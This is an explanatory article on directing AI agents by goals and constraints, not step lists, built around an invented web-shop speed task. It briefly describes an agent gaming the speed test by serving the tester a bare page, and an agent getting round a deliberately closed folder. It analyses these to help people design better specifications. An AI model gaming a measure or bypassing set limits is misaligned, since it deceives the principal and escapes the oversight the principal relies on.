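# Giving autonomous agents goals and constraints instead of step-by-step instructions

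## What it means to direct an agent by goals

Directing an agent by goals means telling it what result to bring about and what limits to keep to, then letting it choose the actions instead of dictating them one by one. An agent here is a system that chooses and carries out its own sequence of actions toward a goal. Most agents today are software built on a language model (an AI program that reads and produces text), and some are robots. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The goal is the outcome the principal wants, whether or not the principal has fully put it into words.

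Directing agents by goals predates software agents, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, trace the practice to work in management, human factors and economics. In Peter Drucker's work on management, a manager sets goals and constraints before the work starts, stays out of it while it runs, and assesses the result. In Thomas Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, from human-factors research, people no longer operate a machine themselves but plan its task, instruct it, watch it, step in if necessary, and learn from each run. Principal-agent theory, from economics, contributes much of the vocabulary. It also assumes that the agent has its own interests, which the principal must align through incentives, but Baum and colleagues drop this assumption for AI agents. Armies use a similar approach called mission command, in which a commander states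 the purpose and subordinates choose the means.

### One task, written twice

Take an invented example. The owner of a web shop wants every page to load in under two seconds, without any change to prices or to the checkout, and has a fixed budget of $2,000. At first one agent does the work; later the shop puts 200 on it. The owner could write the task for the single agent as a list of steps:

1. Run the page-speed test on every page and save the results.
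2. Convert all product photos to a smaller file format.
3. Set photos further down each page to load only when the customer scrolls to them.
4. Store a ready-made copy of each page for 24 hours, so that the server need not rebuild it for every visitor.
5. Run the speed test again and send both sets of results.

Or the owner could write it as a goal with limits:

> Get every page of the shop to load in under two seconds on the page-speed test. Prices and the checkout must stay as they are. Spend no more than $2,000 in all. You may edit page templates, images and server settings on the test copy of the site; I publish changes to the live site myself. Most of our customers use phones. The product photos come from a supplier's server, which we do not control.

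The writer of the list of steps had already decided that heavy photos and repeated page-building were slowing the site down, picked the remedies and put them in order. If the real cause is an advertising script that every page loads before it shows anything, the agent will carry out all five steps correctly and report that pages still take four seconds to load. The owner will then have to work out why and write another list. An agent given the goal instead looks for the cause, tries a remedy, measures the load time, and tries something else if it hasn't improved. The owner has handed over the diagnosis, the choice and order of remedies, and the response to a failed attempt, but still decides how fast is fast enough, what may not change and how much the improvement is worth.

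Step 4 can also cause a problem, because a page stored for 24 hours can show yesterday's price. An owner who writes steps has to spot this in advance. The sentence about prices in the goal version applies to this problem and to remedies the owner never thought of, provided the agent takes "prices" to include the price on the customer's screen. However, the goal doesn't show the owner what the agent will do to the site before it starts, as the list of steps does.

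### What the principal sets

The goal version directs the agent without choosing its actions. It gives an outcome, which is what should be true when the work is done, and constraints, which are conditions that must hold whatever the agent does to reach the goal. Here the constraints concern prices, the checkout and spending. It also gives information that isn't an instruction, such as the remark about the supplier's server. An agent that has read this remark will not spend half the budget trying to tune a machine that the shop does not run.

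The sentence about the test copy limits what the agent may do. The agent's authority is the set of actions the principal has permitted, which may be narrower than what the agent is able to do. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, similarly distinguishes capabilities, which determine whether an action is feasible, from authority, which determines whether the agent may take it. The shop's agent might have a password that lets it publish to the live site but not have permission to use it. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* includes sample wording that bases this limit on an action's consequences. Under that wording, the agent goes ahead with reversible and read-only actions and prepares a deployment in full, leaving the user's approval as the final step.

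Constraints are easy to confuse with limits on authority. A ban on opening the pricing system limits the agent's authority, but an agent that obeys the ban can still break the price constraint by storing old pages, so the owner needs both the ban and the constraint.

The specification is everything the principal gives the agent to define its task: the stated outcome, constraints, authority and information. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex*, a guide to a feature of the company's coding agent, has an example similar to the web shop. The agent must bring checkout latency below 120 milliseconds for 95 per cent of requests, as measured by a named benchmark (the outcome), while the tests for correct behaviour keep passing (the constraint). It may use only the checkout service, the benchmark files and the related tests (the authority). The guide also recommends stating what evidence will prove success,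 how the agent should choose its next attempt, and when it should give up and report. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* covers information, advising users to point the agent to the documents, logs or plan it must read first.

An agent needs more of this in writing than an employee would. Someone who has worked at the shop for a year knows that the owner would hate to lose the photos, and can ask when in doubt. Baum and colleagues argue that human delegation relies on such shared understanding, which people build up through training and conversation, and that someone delegating to an AI agent cannot count on it.

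### Results to reach and conditions to keep

Some of what the owner wants has to become true once, and some has to stay true all along. In 1988 the computer scientist Leslie Pack Kaelbling, in *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications*, gave the difference a notation. Her paper describes Gapps, a language for programming agents such as the mobile robot at SRI International, a research institute in California. Gapps has three primitive types of goal:

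- do(a), a goal of execution: perform the action a.
- ach(p), a goal of achievement: make the statement p true as soon as possible.
- maint(p), a goal of maintenance: if p is true, keep it true for as long as possible.

The owner's list of steps is a string of do goals. The other version joins one goal of achievement to three of maintenance:

ach(every page loads in under two seconds) ∧ maint(prices unchanged) ∧ maint(checkout unchanged) ∧ maint(spending ≤ $2,000)

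Achievement and maintenance are duals in Kaelbling's logic. The negation of ach(p) is maint(¬p), so an instruction never to let something happen is a maintenance goal. The two kinds of goal differ in what can be checked along the way. For a maintenance goal, an action is correct if the condition is true now and will still be true at the next instant. For an achievement goal, Kaelbling required only that the action be consistent with eventually reaching the goal. She wanted to require actual progress but found no good way to define it independently of the domain. The shop's owner faces the same difficulty. After any edit, a quick comparison shows whether the prices have changed. It is harder to tell whether the edit brought the site closer to loading every page in two seconds, because a page may get slower partway through a rebuild that eventually makes it faster.

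The types also combine. A robot that needs a hammer and a saw from different rooms gets stuck if it runs the programs for fetching both at once. Under Kaelbling's rule, it fetches the nearer tool first, then goes for the other while maintaining its hold on the first. The shop's agent must likewise keep each page fast once it has fixed it, or it will spend the budget undoing its own work.

Kaelbling also let the programmer rank goals. One of her robots must avoid crashing, get a block into a certain room, and avoid bothering people, in that order of priority. It pushes the block itself when it can. If the block is in a corner and the robot would have to drive into the wall to get behind it, the robot drops the lowest-ranked goal and asks a person to move the block. Not bothering people is a preference, so the robot can drop it when the task requires. The shop's conditions are constraints,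 which the agent cannot drop. If $2,000 is not enough to get every page down to two seconds, some pages stay slow.

In Kaelbling's 1988 system, the programmer wrote both the goals and the rules that reduced each goal to smaller goals and finally to commands such as wheel speeds. A compiler turned these goals and rules into a circuit before the robot moved. An agent built on a language model can work out much of the method during the run, without being given such rules. The owner can therefore write shorter instructions, but the agent's actions are correspondingly harder to predict.

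Sifakis restates Kaelbling's pair in current terms. An agent can set aside a transient goal once it has reached it, but it must respect an invariant goal continuously, so invariant goals are constraints. He notes that invariant goals only prevent bad outcomes and transient goals only ensure progress. An agent given only the shop's constraints could satisfy them all by doing nothing.

The wording of a goal does not always show whether it is an achievement goal or a maintenance goal. When the web shop's owner says "Every page loads in under two seconds," she means on the day the agent reports, so this is an achievement goal and the work ends once it is met. The same words could also express a maintenance goal. Pages would then have to stay that fast as the next season's catalogue goes up and the marketing staff add scripts, and somebody would have to keep measuring them.

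### Workflows, agents and mixtures

A developer can also write the sequence of steps into ordinary code and use the language model only for particular steps. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* calls this a workflow, meaning a system in which predefined code paths determine when to call the model and its tools. It reserves the word "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and tool use. A workflow for the shop might take each page in turn, have the model write a leaner version of the template, run the speed test and move on to the next page. The model has some latitude within each call, but it has no way to conclude that the templates aren't the problem.

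According to Anthropic, an agent is often simple to build and is typically a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action based on the results of the last one. The harness is the software around the model that provides its tools, memory, permissions and loop. Part of a specification can be built into the harness. For example, leaving out a publishing tool makes the agent unable to publish, whereas a written instruction only forbids it.

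Most real instructions fall somewhere between the owner's two versions. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which an employee gave the agent an empty code repository and asked it to build a design tool. The agent ran for about 25 hours without interruption and produced about 30,000 lines of code, which OpenAI calls testable but not ready for production. One file held the goals, the non-goals, the hard constraints and a list of checks headed "Done when". Another listed operating steps: follow the plan milestone by milestone, run the checks after each, fix any failure at once, keep changes within scope, and update the documentation. Those steps dictated how the agent should check and record its work, but left it largely free to decide how to write the software.

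*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, treats the constraints on a task, the coarseness of the request and the agent's autonomy in pursuing it as separate dimensions, so a single scale from tight control to freedom would be misleading. The owner could confine the agent to image files and a budget of $50 without prescribing any steps.

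### The measure and the goal

The owner wants customers not to have to wait, but the specification uses the result of a page-speed test, which is easier to check. That result is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal, as are test suites, scores and rewards. Proxy failure occurs when the agent raises the proxy without serving the goal, or at the goal's expense. The shop's agent might set the server to detect visits from the speed test and answer them with a bare page. The test would then show one second while customers still waited four. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish the designer's error from the system's behaviour. Reward misspecification means giving a system an imperfect or incomplete objective. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means that the system exploits loopholes in that objective to score well while subverting the designer's intent. "Reward hacking" and "specification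 gaming" are also common names for proxy failure in general, which has its own body of theory.

### Why the question became practical

When an agent took only a few actions before stopping, a vague goal did little harm because the user could correct the next action. Correcting each action stops working as runs grow longer. Baum and colleagues give the example of an agent that handles a researcher's correspondence, dozens of items an hour. If she reviewed each action, she would again be making every decision herself and would lose the time she had hoped to save.

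The longest agent runs grew longer over 2025 and 2026. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches (the 99.9th percentile) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The median stayed at around 45 seconds, so most use was still brief and closely supervised. Agents have also become more capable. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, November 2026) reported OpenAI's claim that agents now complete 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Those hours are the time a person would need, so they are a poor guide to how long the agent runs.

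Advice to users has shifted in the same direction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* says that older prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. It recommends describing the desired result instead, and giving step-by-step instructions only when every step is required. The guide offers this as a starting point for developers to test on their own tasks, and presents no comparison of the two styles.

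## Choosing between a goal and a list of steps

Three reasons suggest that goals will work better than steps for many tasks, even without a comparison of the two styles. People have too little attention to dictate every action of several agents. An agent learns facts during the work that its principal doesn't have. A fixed list of steps also fails when circumstances change. Only one of these reasons may apply to a given task. For instance, a person with a single agent and a free afternoon has enough attention to dictate each step, but may still know less than the agent about why a page is slow.

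### How many agents one person can direct

Researchers in human-robot interaction put the attention argument into numbers long before language-model agents existed. In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a way to estimate how many robots one person can operate at once, a number they called fan-out. It depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its operator turns away. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it going again. (They preferred to speak of interaction effort, because most of it is thinking, which is hard to time.)

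A robot that needs 4 minutes of instruction and then works alone for 20 occupies its operator for 4 minutes in every 24. That is a sixth of her time, so she can keep six such robots busy. In general:

agents per person = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Now suppose she writes out a goal with its limits instead of giving short instructions. This takes her 10 minutes instead of 4, and each agent then works alone for 60 minutes instead of 20. She can direct 60/10 + 1 = 7 agents, only one more than before. Unattended time has tripled, but instructing takes two and a half times as long, which cancels most of the gain. If the goal took 12 minutes to write, she could direct six agents, the same as before, and at 15 minutes only five. A goal therefore saves attention only if unattended time grows by a larger factor than the time spent instructing.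 Answering the agent's questions and reviewing its results also count as interaction time.

Olsen and Goodrich noted that a robot that took instructions in formal logic might run by itself for a long time, but writing the logic could take so much effort that the operator would end up with less free time than before. They also noted that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Similarly, an agent that works unattended for an hour has saved nothing if it could have finished in ten minutes with two corrections.

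Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested how robots' autonomy affects the number one person can keep active. Eight people raced for prizes to find 10 targets in simulated mazes, each with 18 robots available. They directed every type of robot the same way, by dragging a marker to the place it should reach. On average, participants kept 1.46 robots active when the robots stopped at the first obstacle, 2.94 when they bounced off obstacles, and 5.11 when they planned routes around whatever they could sense. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the figure for the route-planning robots was 9.09. Since participants gave all three types the same kind of instruction, the gain came from the robots' ability to carry it out, so stating a destination saves little attention if the agent gets stuck on the way.

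Neglect time also depends on the person. Olsen and Wood first measured it by letting robots run alone toward random targets, but these values were too high. Participants stepped in early when a robot was heading for a dead end, and they set closer destinations because they didn't trust it to go as far as it could. An owner who gives her agent an hour's work but checks on it every five minutes has a neglect time of five minutes.

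The formula assumes that every robot gets help as soon as it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped this assumption and added waiting time to the denominator:

agents per person = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

A robot may wait because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed that it is in trouble. In the first example, four minutes of waiting reduces the number of agents one person can supervise from six to 20/8 + 1 = 3.5. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of one person supervising four drones, counting the waits lowered the predicted capacity by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. The reduction was still 36 per cent in a highly automated version that called on the operator only for exceptions. Waiting usually does less harm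 with software agents, which lose only time, than with drones, which can miss their targets. But operators are at least as likely to lose track of software agents, which may each run for an hour on a different problem.

Even with all this, the web shop's owner can't manage 200 agents if she instructs them one at a time. She would need 34 people at six agents per person, or 29 at seven. Instead, she has to write one specification for all of them. If writing it takes an hour and the agents then work for an hour, each agent takes 0.3 minutes of her time, and the original formula gives 201 agents. If each agent also needs one minute of her individual attention, the number drops to 47. In a large group, the small amount of attention each agent needs from the principal matters far more than the time spent on the shared instructions.

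### Symphony

OpenAI's engineers reached a similar limit with Codex. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *Une spécification open source pour l’orchestration de Codex*, report that most engineers could comfortably manage three to five sessions at once, and that productivity fell beyond that. They forgot which session was doing what, jumped between windows to put agents back on course, and had to work out why long tasks had stalled halfway.

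In April 2026, OpenAI released Symphony, a system that reads a team's project board and gives every open ticket its own agent and workspace. If an agent crashes or stalls, Symphony restarts it. The engineer describes the work in a ticket and reviews the result, but no longer steers the agent's session in between.

The early versions still fixed much of the process. Codex changed the code, and ordinary software handled everything else, such as submitting the change and running the tests. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found this too restrictive, because Codex could also open several pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) and respond to reviewers' comments. They gave it the tools to do so and replaced strict transitions between stages with objectives, much as a good manager gives a team member a goal.

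According to Kotliarskyi and colleagues, some teams at OpenAI merged six times as many pull requests in the first three weeks. OpenAI reported this figure about its own product, Symphony, for teams it selected and without a comparison group. The figure measures volume, and a team can raise it by splitting its work into smaller pieces. Symphony also handled the slow last stage before a merge and let a product manager and a designer request features directly, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from giving agents objectives.

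Once engineers assigned whole tickets, however, they could no longer correct an agent partway through, and some results missed the point completely. *Building Symphony*, a post by the engineer who built the system, describes his remedy. He rewrites the ticket and moves it to a state called "Rework", and the agent starts over with instructions to avoid its earlier approach. A correction that might have taken one sentence during a session now requires a whole new attempt, which is acceptable when the attempt is software that the team can throw away.

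The same post reports a test on a simple to-do application that nobody had prepared for agents. Parallel agents kept breaking each other's work, got stuck resolving conflicts and struggled to get a working environment. OpenAI's team had already prepared its code and tests for agents during an earlier project without hand-written code, so its results may not carry over to a team that starts with Symphony alone. Even with that preparation, OpenAI's engineers work interactively with Codex on problems that are ambiguous or need strong judgement.

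### Two experiments with groups of robots

Controlled experiments can separate the effect of the level of instruction from the effects of other changes that come with a new tool. In *Mixed-Granularity Human-Swarm Interaction*, Patel, Xu and Pinciroli (2019) had ten first-time users move an object into a marked area with a tablet and a group of robots. In one task, participants could only move up to four robots individually. In the other, they could also drag a virtual copy of the object to its destination, and the robots would then surround the real object and push it there on their own. Participants gave a median of 52 commands in the first task (range 8 to 118) and 1 in the second (range 1 to 8). They also found the second task less mentally demanding.

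The paper does not report varying the order of the tasks, so practice may have helped, though it can hardly explain a fall from 52 commands to one. The comparison measured effort, through commands and ratings, but not the speed or quality of the work. It also did not test goals alone, because participants in the second task could still move single robots. Patel and colleagues had shown in a preparatory trial why that control might matter. Five robots had to move two objects, and one object had only a single robot, which could not move it until a person assigned more robots. The robots had a goal but no procedure for redistributing themselves, and the person could see the whole floor.

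An earlier experiment by Kolling and others (2013) had the opposite result. People had to spread a group of robots through an area, either by commanding the robots directly or by placing beacons that attracted them. Direct commands worked better, especially with many robots and many obstacles. Patel and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task. When several robots push one object, a user can express everything she wants by moving that object on the screen, but there is no single object to move when the robots have to spread out.

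Yadav, Jörg and Jain (2026), in *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper*, used a stricter design. Twenty-four participants in virtual reality had 90 seconds to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen with a robot sheepdog. Each participant herded both a tightly grouped flock and a loose one with each of two interfaces, and the order of the interfaces was balanced across the group. One interface was a joystick that controlled the dog's movement continuously. The other had buttons that told the dog to circle the flock to the left or right, drive it toward the pen, or stop, and the dog worked out its own path for each command.

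Participants penned about 20 animals on average with the commands and about 10 with the joystick. They rated their workload, on a 21-point scale, at an average of 9.66 with the commands and 11.87 with the joystick. Yadav and colleagues had expected the commands to have a larger advantage with the loose flock, which was harder to herd, but found no significant difference. Although the commands doubled the score, ten of the 24 participants preferred the joystick, some because they wanted control at all times. Fourteen said a mixture of the two would be ideal. One of them liked the commands but thought the dog circled the flock too tightly, and wanted a button to adjust this.

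This experiment is often closer to comparing a long list of steps with a short one than to comparing steps with a goal. Participants could not tell the dog to "get all the animals into the pen" and let it decide when to circle and when to drive. The designers had also built good herding methods into each command, such as keeping outside the flock and pushing from behind it. The experiment supports handing over the details that an agent handles well, but it doesn't show whether participants would have done even better by handing over the whole job.

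### Facts that only the agent has

The argument from local knowledge comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek opposed central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) because much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper who fills half-empty ships earns his living by knowing which ship has room today. A planner who works from statistics gets such facts too late or not at all. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decisions that depend on these facts.

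The shop's agent is on the spot in this sense, because it reads the server's logs, opens the page templates and measures the effect of each edit. However, the shop's owner could read the same logs, which Hayek's planner could not. She lacks the time and perhaps the skill, so in her case much of this argument reduces to the argument about attention. It gives a separate reason to prefer a goal when the facts appear only during the work. Neither the owner nor the agent knows how much time the advertising script adds until someone removes it and measures again, so a list of steps written in advance cannot depend on the answer.

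Hayek also recognised that local knowledge is not enough. He held that the person on the spot needs to know about the rest of the economy too, and that prices convey this in compact form. The shop's agent has no equivalent source of information. If the supplier plans to replace every product photo next week and only the owner knows, the agent may spend its budget compressing photos that are about to disappear. The more a principal knows about the circumstances around a task, the more she must either tell the agent or decide herself.

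### When circumstances change

Whoever writes a list of steps has to predict what each step will do. They can add branches ("if the page is still slow, try this"), but ten steps with two possible results each can produce up to 1,024 different paths. A goal spares the principal this work, because the agent can compare the current state with the desired one and choose its next action. The agent itself can also change, as it did at OpenAI, where the early Symphony process suited a model that only edited code but held back one that could also deal with reviewers.

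However, a list that breaks down can be useful. Suppose the third step is to open a folder of photos, and the agent finds that it has no access. An agent with only the list stops and reports the problem, while an agent with a goal may look for another way to reach the photos. Finding one saves the principal some trouble if the lack of access is an accident, but if someone closed the folder on purpose, the agent should have stopped. Adapting to obstacles is an advantage only when the principal would want the agent to get past them, so the specification has to include deliberate obstacles as limits.

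### Where steps are safer

Pursuing a goal involves trial and error. The shop's agent can try a remedy, measure the result and undo the change, as long as it works on a copy of the site. It cannot undo an email to 40,000 customers, a payment to a supplier or the deletion of the only copy of a file. The principal has to judge such actions before they happen, and a list of steps lets her read them in advance. The rest of the task can still be given as a goal. For example, the agent can be free to find out which photos are unnecessary but have exact instructions for deleting them.

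Some procedures protect people through the order of their steps. A bookkeeper gets a second signature before she pays a large invoice. A technician restores a backup on a spare machine to check that it works before he upgrades the database. Without these checks, the supplier would usually still get the money and the new database would usually still run. An agent told only the result therefore has no reason to take a precaution that uses time and seldom finds a problem, so the principal has to write down the order of the steps.

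Someone who needs one step to come before another can require that order without dictating every step. For example, "No payment before a second person has approved it" is a constraint, or in Kaelbling's terms a goal of maintenance, and it leaves the agent free to choose how to prepare the payment. This works well for one or two such conditions. When nearly every step must follow another, it is simpler to write a list of steps, since the constraints would amount to one anyway.

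Other outcomes cannot be measured reliably. When a former customer asks a shop to delete her personal data, the shop wants no copy to remain, but it cannot search places it has forgotten about. It can check whether the agent followed the prescribed steps for the order system, the mailing list, the support inbox and the backups. If the shop specifies only the outcome, it has to rely on the agent's claim that no copy remains.

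### Two questions for choosing

In 1979 the management scholar William Ouchi, in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, set out when an organisation should supervise what its workers do and when it should measure what they produce. His answer depends on two questions. Can the organisation measure the outcome? And does it understand the method, so that it knows which actions will lead to that outcome? Applied to agents, with four tasks from the web shop, his grid looks like this:

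| | The principal understands the method | The principal does not understand the method |
|---|---|---|
| **She can measure the outcome** | Steps or a goal, whichever is cheaper: resizing 3,000 product photos | A goal: getting every page to load in under two seconds |
| **She cannot measure the outcome** | Steps: deleting a former customer's personal data | Neither is enough: replying to an upset regular customer |

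Resizing the photos is easy to describe and check, so a short program will do it as well as an agent, and probably at lower cost. A goal suits the slow pages, because the owner can time them but doesn't know what slows them down. For the data request, she knows where to look but has no test for success, so she lists the steps for the search.

No procedure reliably placates an upset customer, and if the customer leaves, the owner will never know whether a different reply would have kept her. Ouchi's example of work with both problems was a research laboratory. He thought organisations manage it by choosing people who share their values and trusting them, which he called clan control. The owner cannot rely on years of shared experience with a software agent, but she can have it draft the reply and then edit and send it herself, much as OpenAI's engineers stayed in interactive sessions for work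 that needed judgement.

It is easy to answer the first question too generously. If the owner's only measure is a proxy that the agent could satisfy without helping customers, the task belongs in the bottom row until she finds a better measure. The second question is about what she actually knows, which may be less than she thinks. The owner who wrote five steps for speeding up the shop thought she understood the method, but she would have missed the advertising script.

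Ouchi's grid also leaves out whether a mistake can be undone. Suppose the shop must move its order records to a new server. The owner can measure success by checking that every order arrived intact, and she doesn't know how to do the move, so under the grid she should give the agent a goal. But a failed attempt on the live records could lose orders for good. She can let the agent work toward the goal on a copy of the records until the move succeeds. The agent then writes down the steps that worked, somebody checks them, and the agent follows exactly those steps on the live records.

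## Stating the outcome

The web shop's owner can state her agent's goal by describing the finished site, assigning a number to each result, writing a logical formula, supplying a test, or explaining what she wants in ordinary words. Each method specifies some parts of what she wants but not others.

### Five forms of one goal

A target state describes the world as it should be when the work ends:

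> Every page loads in under two seconds. The prices and the checkout are unchanged. Total spending is $2,000 or less.

A description of the final state doesn't restrict how the agent gets there. An agent could set every price to zero for an hour while it tests the site, then restore them, and the final state would still match. The description also doesn't rank failures. If loading every page within two seconds proves impossible, the owner would rather have every page load in 2.1 seconds than have half load in one second and half in ten, but both results miss the target. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a textbook grid that contains a goal square and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start.

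A reward function ranks failures by attaching numbers to what happens. In reinforcement learning, which trains programs by trial and error, the program learns to act in ways that bring the highest total. For the shop, the numbers might be:

- 10 points for each page that loads in under two seconds when the work ends
- minus 1 point for each dollar spent
- minus 5,000 points for each edit to a price or to the checkout

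Partial results now earn points, but the scoring also lets the agent trade page speed against price changes, which the owner never intended. If one price edit would make 600 more pages fast, the agent would gain 6,000 points and lose 5,000, so under this scoring it should make the edit. Many side effects are also hard to score. Abel and colleagues cite earlier researchers on the difficulty of assigning a value to a scuffed wall or a dropped fork.

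Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic. F means "at some point" and G means "at every point from now on", so the goal becomes:

F(every page fast) ∧ G(prices unchanged) ∧ G(checkout unchanged) ∧ G(spending ≤ $2,000)

F and G correspond roughly to Kaelbling's goals of achievement and maintenance. The formula rules out the hour of zero prices, and no number of fast pages can make up for a changed price. If the owner writes FG(every page fast), the pages must become fast at some point and then stay fast. However, F sets no deadline. A formula is also either true or false, so 1,999 fast pages out of 2,000 fail as badly as none. Somebody also has to define "prices unchanged", including whether an old price on a stored page counts as a change.

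The owner can write such definitions as a program, called an acceptance test. It might load every page five times on a simulated phone, compare each displayed price with the price list, place an order for a test product and check the total on the invoice. The agent can run this test after every edit. But the test covers only what the owner thought to check, so it would still pass if the photos turned grainy or the search box stopped finding half the products.

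In plain language, the owner might write, "Customers on phones shouldn't have to wait for our pages, and they should see the same prices and checkout as before." This tells the agent who the work is for, which none of the other forms did, and it clearly covers the price on the customer's screen. It leaves open how long a wait is too long and whether a new button colour changes the checkout. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) reviews linguistic research showing that such gaps are common in human language. The owner can combine the forms, using a test for the two-second limit and plain language for the rest.

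### A task that no reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, can capture everything people mean by goals and purposes. Abel and colleagues tested this for the standard kind of reward, a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. They proved that no such reward can express some tasks.

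One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. In the shop, suppose an agent chooses a red or blue banner for the home page and then a red or blue banner for the sale page. The owner doesn't care which page gets which colour, as long as the two differ. Write H for the reward on the home page and S for the reward on the sale page. The four possible totals are:

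- different colours: H(red) + S(blue), and H(blue) + S(red)
- the same colour: H(red) + S(red), and H(blue) + S(blue)

The two totals for different colours add up to H(red) + H(blue) + S(red) + S(blue), and so do the two totals for the same colour. So whatever numbers the owner picks, the two acceptable results can't both score higher than the two unacceptable ones. If she gives the two acceptable results the same score and no result a higher one, the unacceptable results get that score too. Discounting later rewards doesn't help, because it multiplies both S terms by the same factor.

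The difficulty disappears if the agent's state on the sale page includes the colour it chose on the home page, because the owner can then reward blue after red and red after blue. The theorem therefore limits what a reward can express with a given description of the state. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task in a finite environment, or reports that none exists. When they ran it on random tasks in small environments, some tasks had no suitable reward in nearly every setting they tried. Because the tasks were random, this result doesn't show how often useful tasks have the problem.

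The shop's owner probably won't write a reward function, but the same arithmetic applies if she scores each page separately and adds up the scores. That method can't express "use the same layout on every page, whichever layout you choose".

### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a Markov reward suffices. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories of what happens, including gambles between histories. Under their assumptions, a suitable reward exists exactly when the preferences satisfy five axioms:

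- Completeness: for any two options, the owner prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then at some odds a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
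- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event t in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1.

The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, and together they give each history h a single value u(h). With the fifth, anyone can compute that value one event at a time, where r(t) is the reward for event t:

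u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

Since γ(t) is never negative, an earlier event can shrink the difference between two continuations but can't reverse their order. The banner task requires a reversal, because blue is better than red after a red banner and worse after a blue one.

Constraints can break other axioms. Suppose the owner caps her average spending at $2,000 and otherwise wants as many fast pages as possible. Plan A costs $2,000 and fixes 60 pages. Plan B costs $3,000 and fixes 90, so she has to choose A. Now suppose that after she picks a plan, a coin toss decides whether it goes ahead. Plan A then costs $1,000 and fixes 30 pages on average, while plan B costs $1,500 and fixes 45. Both are within the cap, so she switches to B, which violates independence.

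An absolute ban violates continuity. If the owner accepts no chance of a changed price, then no gamble that includes such a chance can be as good as a slow site with the right prices. A penalty in a reward function only lowers the score for changing a price, and an agent that maximises the reward will accept a small enough risk of that for a large enough gain in speed. So the owner has good reason to state her constraints separately from any score.

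It is also hard for a person to state a goal completely. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't encode a goal if the person setting it can't compare the goal's parts. For example, the shop's owner may have no settled view on how much sharpness in a photo to give up to save a tenth of a second.

### Why every stated outcome is incomplete

A better notation doesn't help with situations that the owner never considered. Economists and lawyers have long studied this problem in contracts, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to AI. A complete contract would set the agent's reward for every action in every possible situation. Real contracts fall far short of this. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither side means that the seller must deliver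 after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield list several reasons for such gaps, and most of them apply to the shop. The owner can't think of everything that might happen. Writing rules for each of 2,000 pages would take her more time than the work is worth. Some of what she cares about, such as customers' patience, is hard for anyone to verify. She may also leave a question open on purpose, such as what to do with an old blog, until she knows how slow it is.

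People manage with incomplete contracts because a contract is only part of what governs their work. Suppose someone is paid for each box she carries across a room, and a vase stands in her way. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it. If she broke it, a court might make her pay for it, her employer might dismiss her, and she would probably feel ashamed. Courts and social norms add implied terms to the contract, and her common sense lets her predict them. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes will knock the vase over.

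Adding "never break a vase" would not be enough, because whether breaking one is acceptable depends on the circumstances. If the boxes hold medical equipment that injured people urgently need, people may not care about the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concluded that agents need to be able to work out what a community would consider wrong, and that a fixed list of values would be insufficient.

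They were writing about agents that learn from rewards. A language model has also learned from a lot of human writing, so the shop's agent probably knows that it shouldn't delete customer reviews to save loading time. But no court will fine it, and it has never worked at this shop. It fills gaps with defaults from its training and what it finds in the shop's files, or it asks the owner if the harness lets it. Its defaults fit a typical owner, and this owner may be different.

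### How agents fill the gaps

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models meet unstated requirements. They collected 60 plausible requirements, 20 each for explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated 10 of the 20 requirements for its task, and programs or a language model checked the answers against all 20. In 41.1 per cent of cases, the models met an unstated requirement more than 98 per cent of the time. They reached that rate in 70.7 per cent of cases for formatting requirements, but in only 22.9 per cent for requirements that apply under certain conditions, such as warning travellers about the weather.

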